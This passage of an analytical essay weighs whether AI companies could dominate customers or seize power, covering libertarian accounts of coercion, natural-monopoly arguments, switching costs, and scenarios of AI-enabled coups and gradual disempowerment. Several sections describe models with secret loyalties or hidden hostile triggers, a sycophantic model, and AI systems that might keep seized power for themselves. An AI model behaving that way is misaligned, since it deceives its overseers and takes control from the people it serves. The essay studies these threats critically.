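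Hayek did not think need alone made a relationship coercive. A man may take a distasteful job at a very low wage to keep his family from starving, and only one employer may be willing to hire him. Hayek argued that nobody coerces this man, as long as nobody put him in that position in order to direct his conduct. This is hard to reconcile with his oasis example, in which the owner of the only remaining spring coerces the settlers even though he did not dry up the other one. Presumably the difference is that the owner uses the settlers' thirst to make them serve his ends. But someone who hires a starving man also gets him to serve his ends, so Hayek's distinction seems rather weak.

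Other libertarians attacked the exception. Ronald Hamowy, in *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, imagined a host who invites a guest on condition that he washes all the silver and china. Hayek's test makes this seemingly ordinary contract coercive if the guest cares enough about social prestige. An essay in Mises Daily argues that Hayek was wrong to treat the spring differently from the portrait. Hamowy's example counts against Hayek's phrase about what people most value, but much less against the spring example, because a guest can live without the party.

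Nozick, who held that his drug researcher may refuse to sell, made his own exception, based on how people acquire property. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), he adapted a proviso from John Locke. Someone who takes an unowned thing does not get a permanent right to it if this leaves the people who can no longer use it worse off, unless he compensates them. Losses do not count if they come only from having less left to claim or from his competing with them. The proviso still applies when property is later sold, so nobody may seize or buy up all the drinkable water in the world. Several owners also may not breach the proviso by acting together.

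A person therefore may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The same is true if he owned one hole among many and the rest dried up through no fault of his. But Nozick added in a note that the case would be different if the owner's hole had survived because he took special precautions. Hayek's conditions include no such allowance, because Hayek considered only what the settlers could do now, while Nozick also considered how the owner came to be the only one with water.

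Nozick's proviso also needs a baseline, and the blog Natural Rights Libertarian points out that he was not very clear about what it is. He called the baseline low compared with what a society with private property produces, so he expected breaches only in catastrophes or on desert islands. He also believed a free market would not breach the proviso, since anyone who tries to corner a scarce substance drives up the price of what is left.

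On Nozick's test, a closed AI model resembles the researcher's drug, because rivals can still make their own. A company that bought nearly all the world's advanced chips would be more like the man who buys all the water. Nozick also suggested limiting patents to roughly the time others would have needed to make the same invention. If a rival would have found a new training method within a year, this limit would justify about a year of exclusive rights to it. His reasoning would not oblige a company to publish its model's weights, because keeping them secret does not stop rivals from training their own models.

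Friedman set a simpler and more demanding condition, that exchange is truly voluntary only when people have nearly equivalent alternatives. He thought that monopolies often came from government support or collusion, but accepted that some arise because a single producer is technically more efficient, as with a local telephone service. He disliked private monopoly, public monopoly and regulation alike, but thought that private monopoly, where tolerable, might be the least bad because new technology tends to end it. Lorries and aircraft had ended the American railways' monopoly, while the commission that regulated the railways continued to protect them from lorries. But he conceded that if the service was essential and the monopoly strong, even the short-run effects of leaving it unregulated might be intolerable.

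With these exceptions, Friedman and Hayek accept that an owner can become dangerous when other people's alternatives are bad enough. Hale held that an owner's power depends on how bad those alternatives are, so the dispute is largely a factual one about how often they are that bad. Hale would have to admit that a supplier can demand very little from a hospital that could move to another company's model over a weekend. But if losing the supplier would force the hospital to close its wards, Friedman could not call the contract truly voluntary, though Nozick might still say that the supplier does no wrong.

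### Whether rivals can survive in AI

A philosopher and a law professor, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that AI customers will go on having alternatives. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂, which add up to Q, the condition is

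C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Economists call such costs subadditive. They can arise when production is expensive to set up but each additional unit is cheap to make. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be wasteful. If someone built one, competition would push the price of a ball down to the cost of making one more, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory.

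AI seems to fit this description because training a model costs a great deal and answering a question costs little. Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite speculation that OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and put the cost of answering users' questions at perhaps $5 billion. They compare these costs with the more than $13 billion in revenue that observers expected OpenAI to receive in 2025.

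On these figures, one firm would spend $6 billion to serve those users, while two firms, each paying for training, would spend $7 billion in total, about 17 per cent more. Costs are therefore still subadditive, and the market is strictly a natural monopoly, unless a single firm would run into capacity limits. Goldstein and Salib's figures support the weaker but more useful claim that the market can easily afford the duplicated cost of a second firm. That duplicated cost would be much greater if the fixed cost included all the research and failed experiments a company must fund to stay competitive. With a fixed cost of $20 billion, two firms would spend $45 billion where one would spend $25 billion.

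Goldstein and Salib expect rivals to persist mainly because imitation keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion would cost a follower $125 million two years later. Capabilities also rise slowly with computing power, following a power law, so a rival that spends much less can still get fairly close to the leader. A company at the frontier can therefore charge monopoly prices only for what no cheaper model can yet do, and not for long. If the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, they argue, a competitor could have waited a few years, built a second line cheaply and undercut the first.

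They also doubt that popularity attracts more users in AI as it does in social media. A social network becomes more useful as it grows because its members use it to reach each other, but people do not use chatbots that way. More users do bring more data, which Verdegem thought would entrench the leaders. But companies now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. This requires good problems and virtual environments, which a company's engineers can build without any customers. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became sycophantic. Customers' tastes also differ, so one model may not suit everyone even if it is better on average.

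Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies are "immensely powerful" despite fierce competition. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition leaves it only about 1 per cent of that as profit. The scenario is not a forecast, but it separates market power from other kinds of power. A company that could not raise its prices might still decide which work its systems will do for a large part of the economy. Goldstein and Salib therefore favour more public governance of the companies' decisions, but oppose most remedies meant for monopolies.

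### How the market could still tip towards a few firms

Someone who expects concentration can accept many of these facts. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, which leaves room for many rivals with weaker ones. Whether those rivals protect a customer depends on how much she would lose by using a weaker model. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 37 per cent of such tasks, while one that is right 98 per cent of the time will finish only about 13 per cent. A firm that sells this kind of work might pay a great deal for the better model, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

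Fixed costs may also grow with the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that where firms can raise quality by spending more in advance, a larger market may lead them to spend more, so the number of leading firms stays small. If customers pay mainly for the best model, the leaders will put their higher revenue into larger training runs, so even if training costs are small relative to revenue this year, they may not be next year. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, adds that skilled researchers are scarce and a new company cannot quickly train more.

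Data from use could become important again as agents take on longer work. A company whose agents do a million accounting jobs can see where they fail and how accountants correct them, then turn those failures into training problems, while a rival without customers would have to guess where its agents fail. Goldstein and Salib describe a similar case in which a model learns an electrician's work by watching on video and directing a person on site. They see only weak evidence that user data will hold back AI progress, and suspect that well-designed rewards may be scarcer than data.

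Goldstein and Salib's essay says least about bundling, because they deliberately leave out firms that operate in several connected markets, such as chips, cloud computing and models. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe parts of this supply chain as monopolistic or oligopolistic, and Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a cloud company with its own models and applications could favour them over competitors' products. Suppose a company includes its own model in its office software at no extra charge. A rival's model might be worth 10 more to a customer, but if it costs 15, she will keep the included one. If enough customers do the same, the rival cannot pay for its next training run.

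The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett (2026) replies that large platforms compete with one another and with specialists in particular parts of the business. This competition would limit what any of them could charge for the whole bundle. It would help a customer much less if she wanted to change only the model, since she might also have to move her documents and retrain her staff.

These pressures would also reinforce one another, because a popular bundle brings in revenue and data that help its owner build the next model. A few firms could therefore keep the customers who most need the best model, even though imitation is cheap. The number of customers they keep would depend on how quickly followers catch up and how much people will pay to avoid waiting.

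### The same terms from every seller

Even in a competitive market, rivals may all offer the same terms. Friedman's example of the Hollywood blacklist supports this objection better than he intended. From 1947, Hollywood blacklisted about 150 writers as suspected communists or sympathisers. Friedman condemned the blacklist as a collusive arrangement that used coercion to prevent voluntary exchange, and argued that it failed because the market made it costly. By early 1959, according to a Time report he quoted, blacklisted writers were responsible for at least 15 per cent of current Hollywood films. One of them, Dalton Trumbo, had won an Academy Award under the name Robert Rich.

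The market gave these writers a living, but for more than a decade they generally had to work in secret, even though they had several studios to choose from.

Sellers can also arrive at the same terms without colluding. Suppose four AI companies all reserve the right to close an account without giving a reason. If one gave up that right, it would attract some cautious, honest customers, but also the fraudsters the other three had thrown out. It might well lose money on the change, so every company keeps the clause even if most customers would prefer a market without it. Competition does little about terms that hurt only a few people. A company that forbids certain kinds of research on its model may lose a handful of subscribers, and its rivals have little reason to try to win them.

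Friedman thought the market serves minorities better than voting does, because each person can buy the colour of tie they like, whereas a law imposes one choice on everyone. This is true when someone finds it worthwhile to make the unusual tie. If no AI company offers the terms a customer wants, her remaining option may be to run an open-weight model herself, if she can afford the compute and the model is good enough.

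Another reply draws on Hayek, who recommended stopping a monopolist from coercing people by requiring him to charge every customer the same price and forbidding all discrimination. Such a rule would make it hard for an owner to use his control to direct a particular person. Hayek also thought that people who obey general rules, laid down without regard to particular cases, are not subject to anyone's will. A rule of equal treatment would help the software founders who dared not criticise their supplier, because the supplier could not single them out by raising their prices or closing their accounts.

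But Hayek's chief safeguard against oppressive general rules was that they also bind the people who make and apply them. A legislator who votes for a speed limit has to obey it too, whereas a company does not have to accept its own terms as a customer, so it may not notice or much care how harsh they are.

Hayek also thought that buyers are independent of sellers largely because sellers want payment and care little what buyers do with the goods. He warned that buyers would depend heavily on sellers' beliefs if sellers supplied only people whose ends they approved of. AI companies do care what their customers do, and as Marciniak observed, their terms may determine what research is allowed. The companies may have good reasons for some of these limits, such as keeping people from building weapons. But a customer with four suppliers still needs one of them to approve of her purpose, and competition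 among them doesn't help her if all four disapprove.

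## The view that advanced AI frees its owners from needing other people

### The people who can refuse

Competition protects customers and workers only as long as owners need their money or labour. A newer argument is that advanced AI may end this need. Rulers and owners have always relied on workers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. If machines did their work, their refusal would achieve very little.

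The first half of the argument, that rulers depend on other people's cooperation, is old. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume observed that the governed are always physically stronger than the few who govern them. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who controlled them, like men, because their obedience depended on what they thought. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

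A company owner who wanted to use the firm's products to spy on judges would need engineers to build the tool and managers to keep quiet about it, and any of them could resign or go to the police. Simpson concluded that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. If AI systems did these jobs, that freedom would depend on the virtue of far fewer people.

This could happen long before machines had replaced everyone. Suppose a ruler gives a plainly unlawful order to a force of 1,000 officers, and the order fails if more than 300 refuse. If all the officers are human and 400 refuse, the order fails. If obedient AI systems fill 800 of the posts, the order succeeds even if all 200 remaining officers refuse.

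### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this argument to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and identified three main risk factors. AI systems that do government or military work might be loyal to the head of the institution rather than to its rules. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else believes are neutral. A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, cyber operations or weapons design.

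A head of state already commands an army and a police force, but cannot be sure that they would obey an unlawful order. AI systems that put his orders above the law would remove that doubt, and he could introduce them openly as a way to make the government more efficient. The head of an AI company has no army, so he would need the systems that governments had bought to be secretly loyal to him, or exclusive access to capabilities that could overcome a government's defences. He would also have to hide his plans from colleagues and regulators. A head of state therefore seems to face fewer obstacles to seizing power, although a company might have the most capable systems for some time before any government understood what they could do.

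80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a careers-advice organisation's short account based largely on the same work, treats military commanders as a separate case. Troops may mutiny when given unlawful orders, which is an informal check on their leaders that autonomous weapons might not provide. The account also cites an Anthropic experiment in which models that otherwise behaved normally kept hidden triggers for hostile behaviour even after standard safety training. This makes secret loyalties more plausible, but a model that misbehaves in response to a trigger is much simpler than one that secretly serves someone in situations nobody foresaw.

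A group that seized power might also lose it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs therefore call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

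Two of the ways they think power could become entrenched correspond to Hume's two groups. In the first, which they call unitary leadership, a ruler or chief executive no longer needs the generals, senior officials or board members who could once have removed him. In the second, human redundancy, everyone else loses the influence that came from their labour, spending and military service.

This definition leaves out some of what republicans object to. If a company could cut most people off from services they needed but never did, it would dominate them on Pettit's account without meeting Stead and Hobbs's second condition. Their definition covers the worst outcomes, so it is less useful for judging whether an owner has too much power today.

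### How a small lead could become a large one

An owner might also come to outweigh everyone else without a coup, by growing faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little of it, but once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

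They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly, but drug development would have to wait for experiments, and courts and legislatures would still work at human speed. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. An owner whose systems worked this fast might finish a project before a regulator could hold a hearing on it.

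Rapid progress does not by itself favour the leader, because its rivals may progress just as rapidly. Suppose two owners start with productive capacities of 1 and 0.8, so that the first leads by 1.25 to 1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, both capacities are always multiplied by the same number, and the ratio remains 1.25 for ever. But suppose each owner's capacity x follows the law

dx/dt = x².

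An owner who starts at x₀ has x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t. At t = 0.9, the leader has 1/0.1 = 10 and the follower has 0.8/0.28, or about 2.86. The lead has grown to 3.5 to 1, although both owners grew by the same law and neither did anything to the other.

The lead can also shrink if growth is slower than exponential, for instance if dx/dt is the square root of x.

| Growth law | Lead at t = 0 | Lead at t = 0.5 | Lead at t = 0.9 |
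|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| dx/dt = x | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| dx/dt = x² | 1.25 | 1.50 | 3.50 |

Under the x² law, the follower reaches each level exactly 0.25 time units after the leader. If one unit is four years, the follower is always a year behind, but far more growth happens in each of the later years.

Growth takes this form only if an owner who is twice as large also grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Suppose an owner has K machines that do all the work, each machine produces A a year, and the owner turns a share s of the output into more machines. Then dK/dt = sAK. If A is constant, growth is exponential. If the machines also do research that makes A rise in proportion to K, dK/dt is proportional to K².

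These conditions are hard to meet. The machines must do nearly all the work, including building chip factories and power stations, because anything that stays scarce, such as skilled people or suitable land, will slow growth as the rest expands. Research must also stay productive. If each discovery is harder to make than the last, A may rise much more slowly than K, and if A hardly rises at all, growth is close to exponential again. The law also cannot hold for long, because under it the leader's capacity becomes infinite at t = 1.

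The leader must also keep its discoveries to itself. Goldstein and Salib's argument that imitation keeps getting cheaper is most damaging to this requirement, because a follower that can copy the leader's methods benefits from the leader's research as well as its own. Selling access to its best model would also help the leader's rivals do research. In this example, then, a company that is ahead has a reason to stop selling its best systems and use them only for its own work, which would leave its customers worse off than an ordinary monopolist would.

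Even a very large economic lead is not the same as rule over others. If a company had 3.5 times its nearest rival's capacity but needed a permit for each data centre, officials could still stop it from expanding.

### Income that no longer depends on people

Owners and rulers might also stop looking after people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that replaced human labour would remove the first reason.

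Suppose it costs a government 10 to educate a child, who will then pay 15 more in taxes over a working life. The government gains 5 by building the school, even if no official cares about children. If AI does the work the child would have done and the extra taxes fall to 2, the government loses 8 by building it. Parents might still prefer human teachers to machines, but Drago and Laine reply that the difficulty is finding someone with a reason to pay for the school.

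Drago and Laine draw an analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil does not need productive taxpayers. Taxes on an AI company might similarly fund a government, while the company sold systems that firms and governments used to replace their workers. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of the OECD's mostly rich member states in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest that a large shift from income taxes to taxes on AI companies would be a sign that the curse had begun.

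*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that Drago and Laine's series adapted, argues mainly that when capital matters more than people do, society has less reason to care about people in general, and those who already hold power become harder to displace. Capital here includes data centres and factories as well as money. The essay warns against reading this as a complaint about rich and poor.

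Drago and Laine acknowledge that the evidence from oil states is mixed. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, has a fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

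Oil income therefore does not force a government to neglect people. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to prevent it. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt, and could withdraw any concessions later. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. But their argument depends heavily on whether machines can replace Hume's mamelukes. If soldiers and police still had to be people, rulers would have a reason to keep at least those people and their families content.

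Democracies also spend a lot on people who bring in little money. Retired people pay less tax than workers and use more health care, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because they vote. A population that AI had put out of work would have far more votes. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that votes matter only to the extent that officials are willing to carry out the result. This is fair, but it shows that the loss of income is dangerous mainly when the people who enforce elections have also become unnecessary.

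*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) restates the argument and proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and generate. It overstates the resource curse by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with Oman's record. Its better point is that if governments will lose their reason to share the income from AI once they no longer need workers, they should pass the tax before then.

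### Losing influence when nobody seizes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) differs from the arguments so far in that people can lose influence without anyone else gaining it. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because people control them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. As AI takes over more of the work and the decisions, both kinds of influence weaken.

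Suppose four companies compete, and one lets AI agents set its prices, choose its suppliers and plan its investments. It makes decisions in minutes that take its rivals weeks. The others do the same or lose their customers. A chief executive who overrules the agents usually loses money, so she learns to stop or the shareholders replace her. After some years the companies pursue whatever succeeds against other automated companies. The chief executives still have the authority to change course, and the shareholders still own everything, but they would lose this control if they used it to overrule the agents.

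The same could happen in government and the media. Governments would tax and consult the firms that produced the wealth, and AI systems would write more of what people read. Changes in one area would also make changes in another harder to resist. People who earned less, for instance, would have less money to support a newspaper or a political campaign.

An oil sheikh, or the owner of an AI company in Drago and Laine's account, has an interest in the arrangement and could change it if he wished. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require such a person, so it fits badly with the idea of power over others, which someone has to hold, and with Pettit's account of domination, which requires an existing agent. The situation Kulveit and colleagues describe would also not count as extreme concentration under Stead and Hobbs's definition. Breaking up the largest company might not help, because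 the pressure comes from competition, which Friedman regarded as the protection against power.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) writes about AI systems that seize power for themselves. He distinguishes three ways in which people might lose by this: others might control them illegitimately, they might lose the ability to build good lives, or humanity might lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He calls the last disenfranchisement. People in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could be disenfranchised while remaining well fed, at least for a time. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

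Handing over tasks is not enough to produce such an outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. A town that lets software run its buses still controls them if it can change the timetable or hire drivers. The chief executive in the example is worse off, because she could take back control only if her rivals did so too. But a law that applied to all four companies might solve that problem, so anyone making the argument also has to explain why legislatures would fail to pass one.

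In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out politics. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. The society they describe slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies produce movements, counter-movements and reversals. He also points out that people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. The expectation of advanced AI could therefore cause a large social conflict before the technology arrives.

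A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could reply that strikes, boycotts and mass protests work because someone needs the people who take part. Late resistance would rely on leverage that AI had already removed. Jedlička's point about expectations addresses this, because people who foresaw the loss would have reason to resist while they still had leverage. His argument makes a smooth decline over several decades look unlikely, but it does not show that these people would win or that a conflict would leave them with more influence.

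### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

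The item on power described particular organisations or groups, above all those that own powerful AI or can use it, gathering so much power and wealth that the benefits were shared unfairly and inequality grew. Assuming governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, experts gave it a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest rating of 3.49, and an average probability of 18 per cent of a catastrophic outcome. They lowered that probability to 11 per cent when assuming governments and companies made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

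All the experts could also name the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, named by 23.5 per cent, after weapons and cyberattacks, named by 26.8 per cent. So more than three-quarters of the experts did not name it among their top three.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 18.0 per cent estimate is 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. This interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual answers varied more widely. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes are, and that power centralisation was one of the risks with more disagreement, because there is no historical record on which to base the estimates.

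These figures are weaker evidence about coups than they may appear. Experts rated concentrated power and unequal benefits as a single item, so an expert could rate it highly while imagining a very unequal but still democratic country. An outcome also counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm such as lasting authoritarian rule. A large economy can lose $100 billion without anyone taking power.

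The panel was not a random sample either. Some experts volunteered, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America, and Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be unusually worried. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The study is fairly good evidence that people who work on AI risks take concentrated power as seriously as the more familiar dangers, but the 18 per cent figure is not a measured frequency.

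### Whether AI will replace people quickly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect many jobs to shift towards supervising AI.

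If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the arguments in this section are much less urgent. Legislatures would have time to respond, and rulers and owners would still need people for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that trying to make AI safe by restricting it to a few developers would itself concentrate power.

But automating one army, one ministry or one company might be enough to seize power, even if AI has not spread through the whole economy. Armies are the sort of place where Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution, though fear of falling behind an enemy could overcome it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will inevitably decide to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems. "Inevitably" is too strong, since officers also have reasons to distrust a weapon they cannot predict.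 An AI company, by contrast, faces few of the usual obstacles to using its own product, because its staff know the systems better than any customer does.

How much office work AI can do without people depends heavily on what one counts. In OpenAI's 2025 study *GDPval*, experienced professionals compared AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of the comparisons. The *Remote Labor Index*, also from 2025, by the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, and the best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of them to an acceptable standard. Models have improved considerably since then, so neither figure describes the systems of late 2026. The gap between the two results suggests that it is much easier for AI to do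 a well-specified task than to take over a job.

The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of whether an owner still needs other people. If AI writes 95 per cent of a company's code but 20 engineers must approve each release, those engineers can still refuse. An owner whose AI writes only 30 per cent of the code, but also controls access to the company's systems and keeps its records, may be able to act without anyone else knowing. Judging how close a company is to not needing its staff requires knowing which decisions still need a person's consent and whether that person understands what they are consenting to.

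The same holds for research, where an AI system may run thousands of experiments while people still choose the problems and check the results. A large amount of automated research therefore does not establish that an owner could dispense with researchers. Sienicki and Sienicki note that many of the scenarios people fear require capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, or social conditions that may never arise. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of an imminent loss of control, but not to delay checks, because the arguments imply that checks will be harder to impose once machines can replace the people their owners need.

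### Rival owners, armies and machines that refuse

Another objection is that several owners would keep each other in check. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The market is concentrated, but a chief executive who tried to seize power would face two others with similar technology and strong reasons to stop him.

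This check is probably strongest while the companies have similar capabilities. In the x² example, a one-year delay matters little at first but eventually leaves the follower far outmatched. Rivals would also have to notice the attempt and have systems they were willing and legally able to use against it. Even then, a balance among owners mainly protects the owners. Medieval barons, for example, often kept one another from ruling the whole country, but this did little to protect the peasants on their land.

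Governments also still control physical force. A company's data centres, staff and bank accounts are all in some country, where police can enter its buildings and cut off the power. A chief executive with powerful software but no soldiers would therefore be vulnerable, at least until he controlled weapons or systems the police depended on. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could stage a coup, whatever the outcome of ordinary disputes between companies and states. It does not apply to a head of state, who would have both the force and the AI systems.

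The remaining safeguard would be to build AI systems that can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour systems that will not help with a coup, whoever gives the order. In principle, such systems could be more dependable than soldiers, who may be frightened or bribed. Human refusal has sometimes mattered a great deal, as when the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov helped dissuade his captain from launching a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises the question of whether military AI systems could allow such disobedience.

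A system might refuse orders too rarely or too often. In many coups both sides claim to be the lawful government, and a machine would have to decide whether to follow the president or the supreme court. If it refused whenever an order was disputed, a legitimate government might be unable to defend itself. Programming it to follow the courts would give control of the army to whoever controlled the courts.

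An AI system's refusal can check the person giving the orders only if that person also cannot retrain the system. If a company's chief executive can replace a model that refuses with one that obeys, the first model's refusal restrains him about as much as a promise to himself, which Pettit does not count as a check. The system's limits would be an outside check only if people he does not control could inspect them and had to consent to any change, so he would again depend on some people who can refuse him.

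A commenter on a LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a person who used AI to take power would also have to trust it, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI systems had aims of their own, they might keep the power for themselves. This gives a careful plotter a reason to hesitate that the sultan did not have, since other men could at least watch the mamelukes. But the same danger makes an attempt worse for everyone else, because people could lose control of the government even if the plotter failed to gain it.

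## Can customers and rivals do without the leading companies?

### What it would cost a hospital to leave

How much an AI company can impose on a customer depends on how much money the customer would lose by leaving, which is an application of Emerson's rule. Suppose a hospital pays a company $1 million a year for a service that drafts discharge letters and schedules operations. The next best service costs $1.2 million a year, and switching would cost another $600,000 for software connections, training and safety checks.

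Over three years, the hospital would pay $3 million if it stayed and $4.2 million if it left. It would therefore accept new terms that cost it up to $1.2 million more over that period, or $400,000 a year. Within that limit, the company could raise its price, let the service get worse, or demand data the hospital would rather keep. If an equally good service were available at the same price, and moving cost only $60,000, the hospital would accept no more than $20,000 a year in added costs.

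More generally, suppose the next best service is worth d dollars a year less to a customer, switching costs S dollars, and the customer plans T years ahead. The customer will then accept a loss of up to d + S/T dollars a year before switching.

| Alternative open to the hospital | Planning 1 year ahead | Planning 3 years ahead | Planning 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $200,000 a year more, $600,000 to switch | $800,000 | $400,000 | $260,000 |
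| Equal service, $60,000 to switch | $60,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |

A hospital that plans only one year ahead will accept worse terms from its supplier before switching, because it has less time to earn back the cost of moving. A supplier can therefore exploit a manager who must balance this year's budget more easily than one who can wait for the savings.

The formula assumes that the hospital can choose when to leave. If moving takes four months and the company gives one month's notice, the hospital must do without the service for three months. At a loss of $300,000 a month, that adds $900,000 to the cost of leaving, so the company can get more from the hospital by threatening to withdraw suddenly than by raising its price.

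If the company spends $150,000 a year on serving the hospital, it would also lose $850,000 a year when the hospital leaves, unless it can sell the same capacity to someone else. The $400,000 is therefore the most the hospital would concede, and it may concede much less if it bargains well.

### How easily customers can change models

Even some of the companies' critics think that models are easy to replace. Von Thun writes in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks and that people and organisations can switch between them fairly easily, though he gives no figures. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so the opposite claim would have better supported his cause.

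Companies do overtake each other in capability. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 154 points from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had 151. An OpenAI customer would have had to switch suppliers that month to keep using the top-scoring model, or accept one that scored three points lower. But the index does not measure how many more of a hospital's discharge letters the lower-scoring model would get wrong.

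A customer could also switch from closed models to open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) suggests that these would be about as capable as the leading models of three months earlier. The customer would not need to buy chips, because several hosting companies can run the same open-weight model and compete on price. It would still depend on the owners of compute, though no longer on the developer. The estimate predates the models of 2026, and an average over tests may hide a longer lag on difficult work.

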